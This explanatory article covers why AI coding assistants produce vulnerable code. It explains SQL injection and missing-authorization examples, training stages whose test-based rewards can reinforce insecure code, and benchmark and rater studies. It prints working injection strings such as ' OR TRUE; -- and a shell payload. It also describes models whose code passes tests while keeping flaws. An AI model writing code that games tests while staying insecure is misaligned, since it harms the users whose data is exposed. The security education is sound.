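# Training coding assistants to write secure code when raters cannot see the vulnerabilities

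## What is a vulnerability, and how are coding assistants trained?

An AI coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, is a language model that writes or changes code based on a programmer's description, in ordinary English, of what the program should do. It often runs the code and fixes it along the way. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as revealing other people's records. A program can work well for years with a vulnerability in it, because honest users rarely type what an attacker would.

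Developers train assistants partly on the judgments of raters, people who compare or score model outputs to produce training data. If a rater compares two working programs and doesn't notice that one has a vulnerability, they have no reason to prefer the secure one. Training on that rater's choices then does little to teach the model to avoid the flaw. A developer who wants secure code has to get information about vulnerabilities from tools that scan the code, security experts, another AI model acting as judge, or attacks on the program while it runs.

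### Example 1: a user lookup

Most web applications keep their records in a database and fetch them with queries in SQL, the standard database language. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a Python function that finds users by name. It might write this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
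```

Or it might write this:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The first function pastes the name between quotation marks in the query's text. The second uses a parameterized query, which has a question mark where the name belongs, and gives the name to the database separately.

A unit test is a small automatic check that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Both versions pass reasonable unit tests, such as one that looks up `alice`, who has an account, and expects one row, and one that looks up `zed`, who has none, and expects an empty list.

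Now an attacker types `' OR TRUE; --` into the name box. The pasted version sends the database this:

```sql
SELECT id, name, email FROM users WHERE name = '' OR TRUE; --'
```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command. `OR TRUE` makes the condition hold for every row, and the two hyphens turn the leftover quotation mark into a comment. The query returns the whole table, including everyone's email address. The parameterized version looks for a user whose name is `' OR TRUE; --` and returns an empty list.

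This is SQL injection, a well-known flaw. *gh-96250* (Jia, Gerlach and Aasland, 2022), a revision of Python's official documentation, used the same string to warn programmers against pasting input into queries. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the reference entry on this flaw, gives a more damaging example, an input that ends the query and adds a command to delete every row. It works on database servers that accept several statements at once. The remedy is parameterized queries, and CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a US government alert to software makers, dates the feature behind them in MySQL, a widely used database, to 2004.

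An ordinary name like O'Reilly does break the pasted version, because the apostrophe ends the name early and the database reports an error. A tester who happens to try a name with an apostrophe will therefore catch the flaw. Deleting apostrophes from the input is the obvious patch and may reduce the risk of injection, but the program then handles the wrong name, as MITRE points out in a similar case.

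### Example 2: an invoice page

The next program shows a logged-in customer an invoice. The web address contains the invoice number.

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    row = db.execute("SELECT number, customer, total FROM invoices WHERE number = ?",
                     (number,)).fetchone()
    return dict(row) if row else ("Not found", 404)
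```

Ana logs in and opens her invoice, at an address ending in `/invoices/1041`. She changes the last digit to 2, presses Enter, and receives this:

```json
{"number": 1042, "customer": "Birch Dental", "total": 2310.0}
```

Ana has no connection to Birch Dental. With a short script, she could go through the invoice numbers and collect every customer's invoices. The query is parameterized, so SQL injection is impossible, but the code doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. Changing the condition to `WHERE number = ? AND owner_id = ?` and supplying the logged-in user's id as the second value would fix this. With or without the fix, the code passes a unit test that logs in as Ana, opens her own invoice (1041) and checks the total.

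Security people distinguish authentication, which establishes who a user is, from authorization, which determines what that user may see. The line `@login_required` authenticates the user, but the program never checks authorization. MITRE's *CWE-639* illustrates this weakness with a nearly identical program. Its interface lists only the customer's own invoices, and the programmer assumed that nobody would request an invoice number outside that list.

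*Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a July 2023 joint advisory from Australia's ACSC and the US agencies CISA and NSA, describes a breach of this kind at a US financial company in 2019 that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. According to the advisory, the flaw persists because each use case is unique, so no simple library or security function can prevent it. Programmers can use parameterized queries out of habit, but they can't write an ownership check without knowing who owns what.

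That makes the invoice page harder to judge than the user lookup. Pasting user input into a query is suspect wherever it occurs, and a reader can see it on the line, whereas no single line of the invoice page is wrong in itself. The same code would be correct if it served press releases, which anyone may read. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* discusses such cases under "business logic", meaning problems that nobody can recognize without knowing the particular business's rules, and warns that automatic code analysis may not easily detect them.

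### CWE numbers, and what tests leave out

MITRE, a US non-profit organization, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that numbers types of software and hardware weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89 and the invoice flaw is CWE-639. The numbers don't indicate severity. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, each entry receives a unique number when it joins the list, along with a description, examples and possible remedies. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). A particular mistake in a particular product gets a different label, a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number.

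MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second and CWE-639 twenty-fourth. The low rank of CWE-639 is a little misleading, because one could reasonably also file the invoice page under a more general entry, missing authorization (CWE-862), which ranked fourth. Any count of flaws by CWE number will have some overlap of this sort.

Functional correctness is whether a program does what was asked on ordinary inputs. Developers usually measure it with unit tests, which cover only a particular set of inputs, T. Two programs that behave identically on T get identical scores, even if they behave differently on other inputs. For the user lookup, T contains two names. The attack string is thirteen characters long, and an ordinary English keyboard can produce 95¹³ strings of that length, roughly 5 × 10²⁵, which is too many to test. A tester who knows about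 SQL injection needs to try only one of them, but that tester is deliberately checking security, not just functional correctness.

A test suite could open every invoice in the database and find nothing wrong with the invoice page, as long as each customer opened only their own. The number 1042 is an ordinary input that causes harm only when Ana sends it. Tests of functional correctness check what should happen in the normal case. Passing them is no evidence of security, which requires that something never happen, for any input from any user.

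### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, shows the usual order: pretraining (followed by midtraining and an extension to longer texts), supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning. Some developers vary this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes the published stages of several open models, including Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before preference training, and an experimental branch of OLMo 3 that skipped fine-tuning.

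In **pretraining**, the model reads an enormous amount of text, including public code, and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the code is good. If programmers wrote the pasted query for 30% of the lookups in a given context (an invented figure), a model that had learned its data perfectly would write it 30% of the time in that context.

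But the same data also contain textbooks, security advisories and patches, so the model also learns what SQL injection is and how to avoid it. For example, the Python documentation prints the insecure line directly under a comment telling programmers never to do this, and a model that trains on the page learns to predict both. A pretrained model may therefore be able to explain a vulnerability that it also writes, since nothing in the pretraining objective requires its code to be consistent with its explanations.

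**Supervised fine-tuning** continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of requests with suitable answers. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which retrains the small open model OLMo 2 1B, computes the training loss at this stage only on the tokens of the assistant's answer. The model learns to imitate the answers, including their security practices. If they always use parameterized queries, the model learns to do the same. But the set contains only examples to imitate, with no pairs that mark a query with user input pasted into it as the answer to avoid. The model therefore learns to imitate any insecure answers in the set just as it does secure ones.

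AI agents can also write the answers. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that got a large share of its coding examples from recorded runs of agents using tools. A developer who selects such runs by whether the final program passes its tests would accept both versions of the user lookup.

In **preference training**, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they chose. One method uses a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict the raters' judgment and gives any answer a score. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

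Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. For each pair, it measures how far the assistant's probability of writing each answer has moved from that of a frozen copy of the assistant. If the probability of the preferred answer has doubled and that of the rejected answer has halved, the ratio of preferred to rejected has grown by a factor of four. Training increases this ratio further, but pushes less the more it has already grown, which keeps the assistant from moving too far from the copy.

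Preference training, by either route, is the first stage in the usual order that can teach the model to avoid something. What it teaches about security depends on what raters notice. If a rater rejects the invoice page because the ownership check is missing, the training directly teaches the model to avoid that flaw. A rater who misses the flaw chooses based on something else, perhaps the layout or the comments, and the model learns that preference instead.

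**Test-based reinforcement learning** replaces the rater with a program that runs unit tests on the assistant's code and bases the reward on whether they pass. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

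Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the user lookup. Two crash and get a reward of 0. Six pass and get 1, four of them with a pasted query and two with a parameterized one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each crash receives −1.73 and each pass receives +0.58. Each pasted query is reinforced as strongly as each parameterized one, and because there are twice as many pasted queries, they receive twice as much reinforcement in total. If all eight attempts had passed, every reward would have equalled the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

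The training signal can even favor the vulnerable code. Suppose the tests for the invoice page create an invoice, mistakenly leave its owner blank, and then open it from a test account. The version with the ownership check blocks access, so it fails the test and scores 0, while the vulnerable version passes and scores 1.

The reward can be any score that a program can compute. The OLMo 2 experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used this kind of group comparison with an automatic verifier for mathematics and instruction following. The developers of Trinity Large preferred automatic rewards wherever a task had an objective check, and used a learned reward model for the remaining prompts, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. Under a rule like that, unit tests would count as the objective check for a coding task, and no judgment of the code's security would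 enter the reward unless the developer added a security check.

### Checks and their errors

Two kinds of automatic check are candidates for that job. The first, static analysis, also called static application security testing (SAST), looks for vulnerabilities by examining code without running it. According to MITRE, a static analyzer typically models how data moves through the program and searches for risky paths from a "source", where input arrives, to a "sink", where the program hands data to something else, such as a database. The pasted user lookup is a textbook case, because the name travels from the function's input into the text of a query. In the invoice page, the number reaches the database safely through a placeholder, so this search finds no risky path.

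An exploit test runs the program and attacks it to check for a given vulnerability. For the user lookup, it could submit `' OR TRUE; --` and fail the program if any rows come back. For the invoice page, it would log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice.

Any check, human or automatic, can miss a real flaw (a false negative) or flag sound code (a false positive). MITRE gives typical causes of both in static analysis for SQL injection. The analyzer may miss a query with input pasted into it if the query reaches the database through a company's own helper function, especially if the analyzer can't read the helper's source code. It may also flag input that the program has already validated properly, because it doesn't recognize the validation.

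Two ratios summarize these errors. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really have a flaw. Recall is the share of flawed programs that the check flags, and so it estimates the detection probability, the chance that a rater or a tool notices a flaw that is present. Here is an invented check on 1,000 programs, of which 200 have a flaw:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
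| Flaw present | 150 | 50 (false negatives) | 200 |
| No flaw | 100 (false positives) | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Precision is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

A check's precision depends on how common flaws are, which is a problem when the check is used as a reward. Suppose training works, and only 20 of the next 1,000 programs have a flaw. A check with the same error rates catches 15 of them, but it also flags an eighth of the 980 sound programs, about 122. Precision has dropped from 60% to about 11%, so nearly nine in ten penalties now fall on sound code.

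A tool's overall recall can also hide the fact that it misses one kind of flaw entirely. Suppose the 200 flaws in the table were 150 SQL injections and 50 missing ownership checks, and the tool caught all of the injections and none of the missing checks. Its recall would still be 75%. Training against a tool that missed a quarter of every kind of flaw would put some pressure on the model to avoid each kind. Training against this tool would teach the model to write parameterized queries, but not to check that an invoice belongs to the user requesting it.

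## How often do coding assistants write insecure code?

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, released in preview that year, 89 unfinished programs to complete. They had designed each program so that a natural way of finishing it could introduce a well-known vulnerability. About 40% of Copilot's 1,689 usable completions were vulnerable. The researchers graded the code with a static analyzer where possible and by hand otherwise.

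Seventeen of the 89 scenarios were small variations on one database task. Rewording the comments made some difference, but the database code already in the file had the strongest influence. Copilot tended to repeat the style it found there, whether that was a parameterized query or one built by string concatenation. A model trained to predict the next token would be expected to do this whether or not the existing style is secure.

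That version of Copilot is long obsolete, so the 40% figure is now mostly of historical interest. But most later studies use the same experimental design. They give a model tasks where a particular flaw is likely, then count how often it appears.

### Veracode's tests of single functions

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has run the same test on successive generations of models since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four flaws. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. Every function could be implemented securely or insecurely. The request doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own static analyzer grades the result.

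The four flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (XSS) and log injection. Weak cryptography means choosing an algorithm that attackers know how to break. XSS lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. Suppose the user lookup's web page prints "No results for" followed by whatever name the visitor typed. An attacker can send a victim a link in which the "name" is JavaScript, and the victim's browser will run it. Log injection, a less serious flaw, lets an attacker add fake entries to a log file. If the program logs each search, a name that contains a line break can create an entry for, say, a login that never happened.

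The average pass rate barely changed for about a year. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, reported an average of 56%. GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 new models, passing 68% of the tests. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain of the series, to an average of 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%.

The breakdown by flaw has changed very little. The 2025 column below comes from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*. The July and October columns come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a software blogger's close reading of Veracode's October post. Each mean is the simple average of the four rates above it.

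| Share of tasks passed | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four flaws | 47.9% | 49% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Average Veracode announced | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

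So a model asked for something like the user lookup will usually write a parameterized query without being told to, but it fails about one time in six. The table doesn't apply to the invoice page, because none of the four flaws involves authorization.

The last two rows don't fit together. Vonk noticed this for October and suggested that the categories might contain different numbers of tasks or carry different weights. Veracode's spring description assigns 20 of the 80 tasks to each flaw, so unequal numbers are unlikely. If the October test kept that design, a model that passed every SQL injection and cryptography task would have 40 passes, or 50%. To reach 62%, it would also have to pass about 24% of the other 40 tasks, which cover cross-site scripting and log injection. The published rates for those two flaws average only 15%.

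Vonk also confirmed that the 18 scores on the October leaderboard average 62%, so the breakdown probably describes a different set of models, perhaps every model Veracode has ever tested. Veracode's split by model size supports this. Larger models averaged 55% and small ones 51%, and no weighting of those two numbers produces 62%. If this is right, the newest models do better on the hard flaws than the table suggests. By the same arithmetic, a model that scores 73% must pass at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, even if it gets everything else right.

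There are also reasons to discount the October headline. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from a stronger set of models. The October announcement compares the top score of 73% with a "previous high of 68%", but a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini on the same 80-task benchmark. Each task is worth 1.25 points, so the best score rose by less than one task in a year. More models now score near the top, although the lowest scores in the October table are still between 44% and 50%.

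Veracode also sells a code scanner, and according to Vonk, its October post concludes that a mid-tier model combined with that scanner beats a top model without one. That may well be true, but the company chose the tasks, wrote the grader and profits from the conclusion.

### Attacks on working programs

Veracode's grader never runs the code. In a July press release, Veracode (2026) contrasted its 56% security rate with a syntax pass rate of about 100%, but a syntax pass only means that the code compiles. A function that compiled but did nothing would pass both checks. Measuring how often a model writes usable code requires testing the same program for both functionality and security. The secure-and-functional rate is the share of programs that work and lack the flaw in question.

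*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models write insecure web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server and handle requests. The researchers asked models to implement 28 specifications, such as one for a login service, in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. They tested whether each backend worked, then attacked it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for about 60% of the tasks. Across the models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working backends.

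*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark with a harder setting. In each of its 200 tasks, an AI agent has to add a requested feature to the existing code of a real open-source project. The researchers chose features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced a working feature in 61% of cases, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure, so about five in six of its working solutions contained a vulnerability.

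Models have since become far better at writing code that works. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report that tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. These models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. But only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to test. So well over half of each model's working answers had the flaw.

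Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for the study but said it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. This is easier to believe because Kabanov used existing benchmarks, which left less room to choose tasks that would suit the sponsor.

Both July studies tested GPT-5.5. It passed 68% of Veracode's tests but at most 36% of those in the other study. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tests.

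### Why the rates differ so much

Benchmark failure rates are higher than the rate of flaws in real programs mainly because of the choice of tasks. Benchmark designers leave out functions that reveal little about security, such as one that formats a date, but real programs are full of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tenth of the functions in a program handle risky input and a model gets 40% of those wrong. Then 4% of the program's functions have a flaw, but the model's failure rate on the benchmark would be 40%.

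*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) found a much lower rate of flaws in public repositories than the benchmarks found in their tests. Schreiber and Tippe analyzed 7,703 GitHub files that developers had attributed to AI tools and detected at least one CWE weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Developers may have fixed some flaws before publishing the files, and those who openly credit an AI tool may not be typical. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often models produce flaws, but it gives reason to doubt the claim in Veracode's spring update, based on 80 tasks, that nearly half of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

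A low rate of flaws per function can still produce a high rate of insecure programs, because an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 30 risky functions and the model has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. This is one reason to expect worse results from whole backends than from single functions.

Working in a whole repository also requires information that writing a single function doesn't. To add a feature safely, an agent has to find out which users may see which records and whether another part of the program has already cleaned the input. The invoice page would be easy for a model if the request stated who owns each invoice, but in a real project that rule might appear only in a different file or be known only to someone at the company. SusVibes tasks are also difficult because a human programmer had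 already got every one of them wrong.

The measured rate of insecure code also depends on the grader. Suppose a version of the user lookup pastes the name into the query, but the rest of the program only passes it names from a fixed list. A static analyzer that checks only the function may flag it, although an attack on the running program would fail. The analyzer would probably pass the invoice page, even though an attack would break it at once. Veracode's very low scores for log injection may partly reflect such differences. A model completing one function often has no information about whether the input comes from an untrusted user or whether an earlier function has removed the line breaks, and an analyzer that treats all input as unsafe will flag the code in either case.

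Attacks can also miss vulnerabilities, because each one tests for a particular flaw. In these benchmarks, an answer that "works and is secure" has survived only the attacks the designers thought to write. If those attacks succeed only against real flaws, the measured secure-and-functional rate is an upper bound on the true rate.

For these reasons, it is unwise to quote a single percentage as the rate at which AI writes insecure code. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models on the same tasks and for showing which flaws a model avoids without help. None of them includes a programmer who might notice a flaw and fix it.

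### Does it help to ask for secure code?

Veracode deliberately leaves security out of its requests to see what a model does by default. One could object that this understates how securely models can write code, since a user who wants secure code can ask for it. If asking were enough, the problem would be easy to solve.

Prompting a model to write secure code also helps show why its code is insecure. A model that can't prevent SQL injection won't learn how from the instruction "write this securely". If that instruction makes a model's code safer, the model could already write safer code, but its training hadn't made it do so by default.

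*BaxBench* tested two kinds of reminder. One told the model in general terms to follow security practices, and the other listed the specific vulnerabilities the attacks would target. With reminders, a larger share of the working programs withstood the attacks, but fewer programs worked. The list also gave more help than a model would normally get, since a user who knew exactly which flaws to expect would hardly need the list. In SusVibes, adding hints about the vulnerability to the feature request didn't solve the problem of insecure code. An agent that knows the name of a flaw still has to find where it would arise in a large project and write a fix that doesn't break the feature.

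*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at the opposite kind of instruction. Some assistants store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. A developer chasing a bug might ask the assistant to remember a preference for some insecure shortcut, and later forget having done so. The researchers took 194 coding tasks with tests for both function and security, 94 of them from CWEval, a benchmark that tests both together. For each task they stored a matching insecure preference, always with the stated reason that it made debugging easier. Then they asked for the code in a new session, without mentioning the preference.

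The stored preferences raised the average vulnerability rate for every model and language tested, by between 2.7 and 50.3 percentage points. On the Python tasks, ChatGPT went from 59.5% to 73.3% and Gemini from 62.7% to 74.0%. These figures average three measures, including the chance that at least one of three attempts is vulnerable, so they are higher than the rate for a single attempt. In one case, ChatGPT switched from SHA-256, a modern hash function, to SHA-1, which researchers have known how to break for years.

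The researchers then tested a remedy on the Python tasks for which a model wrote vulnerable code only when it had a bad preference in memory (29 tasks for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini). They added one sentence to each request: "Please consider potential security risks and write the implementation securely." In a separate condition, they stored that sentence in memory instead.

| | Vulnerability rate | Pass rate on functional tests |
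|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, bad preference only | 53.4% | 77.8% |
| with the sentence in the request | 29.0% | 61.9% |
| with the sentence in memory | 21.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini, bad preference only | 53.8% | 75.4% |
| with the sentence in the request | 20.2% | 69.4% |
| with the sentence in memory | 34.1% | 76.6% |

Adding one vague sentence to the prompt cut the vulnerability rate by more than a third in every case, but it also lowered ChatGPT's functional correctness by 12 to 16 points. In one example, ChatGPT added an unrequested list of permitted software packages, which made the program reject valid input.

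Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which the models wrote no vulnerable code without the bad preference. The sentence therefore undid part of the damage the preference caused, but didn't make the models any safer than they are by default. We can't tell from this result whether it would help on tasks where a model writes insecure code with no bad preference in memory. The models are also old now. The ChatGPT and Gemini tests ran in the summer of 2025, on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

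Some of the study's other measurements are better evidence of what the models knew. Chen and colleagues read all 300 Python programs that each model wrote in each condition and noted whether the answer warned about the flaw. Without any stored preference, ChatGPT gave a warning for 22.0% of its vulnerable programs and Gemini for 13.9%. When the researchers put the insecure preference in the request itself, the figures rose to 67.4% and 57.5%. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote code that passed a user's input to `eval`, a Python function that executes whatever code it receives. It then explained that this was dangerous and recommended a safer function.

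The researchers also asked the two underlying models whether each stored preference might lead to insecure code. GPT-4o flagged all 29 of its preferences, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged all 28. All of these preferences were risky, so the perfect scores alone don't rule out that the models would flag any preference. The same models had written vulnerable code with those preferences in memory, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for flaws of this type.

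SQL injection is one of the two flaws that models usually avoid. Their pass rate on it is above 80%, which would not happen if they simply copied the most common pattern in their training data. This is evidence against the explanation in Veracode's spring update that models learn from frequency rather than correctness. The update's own example is the SQL query with user input pasted into it, which is common in old public code. The explanation works better for Java, where the spring pass rate was only 29%, against 57% to 62% for the other languages. Veracode had found earlier that many models did much worse in Java even on SQL injection. It suspects that old Java code in public repositories is the cause, but it hasn't tested this. Even if that is right, a model that uses parameterized queries in Python but pastes input into queries in Java has almost certainly learned the secure method.

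In Veracode's spring results, OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, which work through a problem before answering, passed 70% to 72% of the tasks, compared with an average of 55%. Veracode compares the reasoning to an internal code review that catches insecure code before the model answers. If that is right, the models already had some of the knowledge and needed time to use it. But they may also differ in other parts of their training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Veracode found no similar jump in other companies' models.

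A missing incentive can't fully explain the insecure code, though. A model can't learn who owns invoice 1042 from a security reminder. If that information is in neither the request nor the code, the model has to ask or guess. The SusVibes result suggests that even when the information is somewhere in the project, agents often fail to connect it to the feature they're writing. Training that rewarded secure code might teach agents to look for such rules, but they would have to acquire that skill, whereas they already know how to write a parameterized query.

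The loss of functional correctness also matters for training, because test-based reinforcement learning would penalize any extra caution that makes programs fail their tests.

### Flaws in released software

All of these rates come from tasks that researchers set. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* instead starts with vulnerabilities that people have found in real software. ("Vibe coding" is slang for letting an AI write a program without reading the result closely.) Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, the project linked 78 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to code written with AI tools and rated 43 of them high or critical.

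For each published security advisory, the project looks for the commit (a saved change to the code) that fixed the problem. It then uses the software's history to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. It checks that earlier commit for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model reads both commits and judges whether the AI-assisted one caused the vulnerability.

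Unlike Veracode's test, the ten most recent cases on the project's page include no SQL injections. At least three are failures to control who may do what, like the invoice page. In one, a chat feature of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, was meant to accept commands only from approved users, but it recognized them by display name as well as by account ID, so anyone could get in by changing their display name to match an approved ID. The code checks authorization and looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that users can rename themselves.

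Ten cases are too few to show which flaws AI writes most often, especially since five of them come from OpenClaw. But the flaws people find in AI-written software do include kinds that Veracode's benchmark doesn't cover.

The monthly count rose quickly in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 cases for January, 15 for February and 35 for March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the university's own account, gives about 18 for the last seven months of 2025. The count would rise if AI-written code were getting worse, but also if people used the tools more, if more tools signed their commits, or if researchers examined more of the affected projects. Nobody has a good figure for how much AI-written code exists, so a rate can't be calculated.

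The 78 advisories are about 0.2% of the 46,831 that the project scanned, but that percentage doesn't measure the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused. The project could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories it scanned, or about 11,200. Among these, the method can detect an AI tool only if the tool left a signature, a limitation that Vibe Security Radar acknowledges. The method also doesn't cover closed-source software.

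Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound and should not be treated as a ratio. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written. Most traces of AI use had disappeared from its history, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Missing traces also make comparisons between tools unreliable. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the detected cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

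Other researchers who look for AI-written code have had the same problem. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers don't always declare that they used AI, and that they mix its code with their own. Even a commit declared as AI-assisted may contain a flaw that a person wrote. Human-written commits can also be mistaken for AI-written ones. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) warns that commit records contain whatever the author chose to enter, and that a tool's name can also be a person's, as with Claude.

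*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that any single detection method can badly undercount commits by agents like Claude Code, which mostly signs as a co-author and seldom uses a separate bot account. It also found that commits by AI agents preceded later human bug fixes less often than chance would predict, the opposite of what one would expect if the agents were introducing an unusual number of bugs. The researchers favor the explanation that developers mostly give these agents bug fixes and maintenance work. The result also covers all kinds of bugs, and a vulnerability that never causes a crash can go unfixed for years.

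## Can the people who rate code see its vulnerabilities?

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of whether raters notice vulnerabilities. Its benchmark, CodePrefBench, uses 1,364 pairs of programs to test how well people and AI models judge code. The human judges were 18 software developers. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, and 95% had programmed for more than two years.

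### Two programs, one of them vulnerable

In 207 of the pairs, one program has a vulnerability and the other doesn't. The vulnerable programs came from CyberSecEval, a collection of Python code in which static analyzers had found flaws. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, repaired each program, and the researchers ran the analyzers again to confirm the repair. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the requests so the wording wouldn't favor either program. One original request, for example, asked for a "SHA1 hash", which is insecure.

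Three developers judged each pair of programs, and the majority's answer counted. They could call the two programs equal, which earned half a point. On security they scored 59.7%, not much better than the 50% they would have got by calling every pair equal. The same developers did much better on other pairs in the benchmark, where they had to tell working code from broken code or fast code from slow code.

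| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Pairs called a tie | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Pairs with the right program chosen | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Share right when the majority chose | 93% | 78% | 87% |

The last two rows follow from the scoring rule. Ties on 73.9% of the security pairs contributed 36.95 points to the score, so the other 22.75 points must have come from correct choices. The majority made a choice on only 26.1% of the pairs, so about 87% of its choices were correct (22.75 / 26.1). In whole pairs, that is 153 ties, 47 correct choices and 7 wrong ones.

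The developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program. Their main mistake was seeing no difference in security between the two programs, and a tie provides no training signal. When they did choose one as more secure, they were right more often than when they chose one as more efficient.

The developers also didn't realize they were missing vulnerabilities. They reported high confidence in 80.8% of their security judgments and very high confidence in the rest, so a company that collected such ratings couldn't find the bad ones by looking for low confidence. Some developers did write in their notes that security was hard to assess without specialist knowledge, whereas they could check correctness by running the code.

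In one of the wrong choices, all three developers preferred the vulnerable program. Both programs took the number of a running process and called a system utility, `ps`, to look it up. The vulnerable one used `os.popen`, which passes text to the operating system's command shell. If someone enters `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number, the shell runs it as a command and deletes files. The other program used `subprocess.run`, which started the utility directly and treated the same input as harmless text. The vulnerable program makes the same mistake as the one in the user lookup, but with a shell instead of a database.

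Each developer spent about nine minutes on average on a security or efficiency pair, compared with 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair, so they were not careless. At that rate, three people spent roughly 93 hours on the 207 security pairs and made 47 correct choices, or about two hours per correct choice. Liu and colleagues put the average cost of a pair across the whole benchmark at $6.10, but they used California's minimum wage, which is far below what most developers earn.

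Majority voting probably hid some flaws that only one developer noticed. If each of the three developers independently had a 31% chance of choosing the secure program and otherwise called a tie, at least two would choose it about 23% of the time, which matches the result. But at least one would choose it 67% of the time. Real raters tend to notice the same easy flaws, so the share of flaws that at least one developer noticed is probably between 23% and 67%.

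The developers scored 59.7% on flaws that an automatic tool had already found, which should have been among the more recognizable ones. The benchmark gives no reason to expect better results on something like the invoice page, where no line is suspect in itself. However, static analyzers also flag sound code. If some of the 207 "vulnerable" programs were harmless, a tie was the right answer for them, and the developers did somewhat better than their score. It seems unlikely that false positives explain most of the 153 ties, but nobody checked the labels by attacking the programs.

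### How AI judges did on the same pairs

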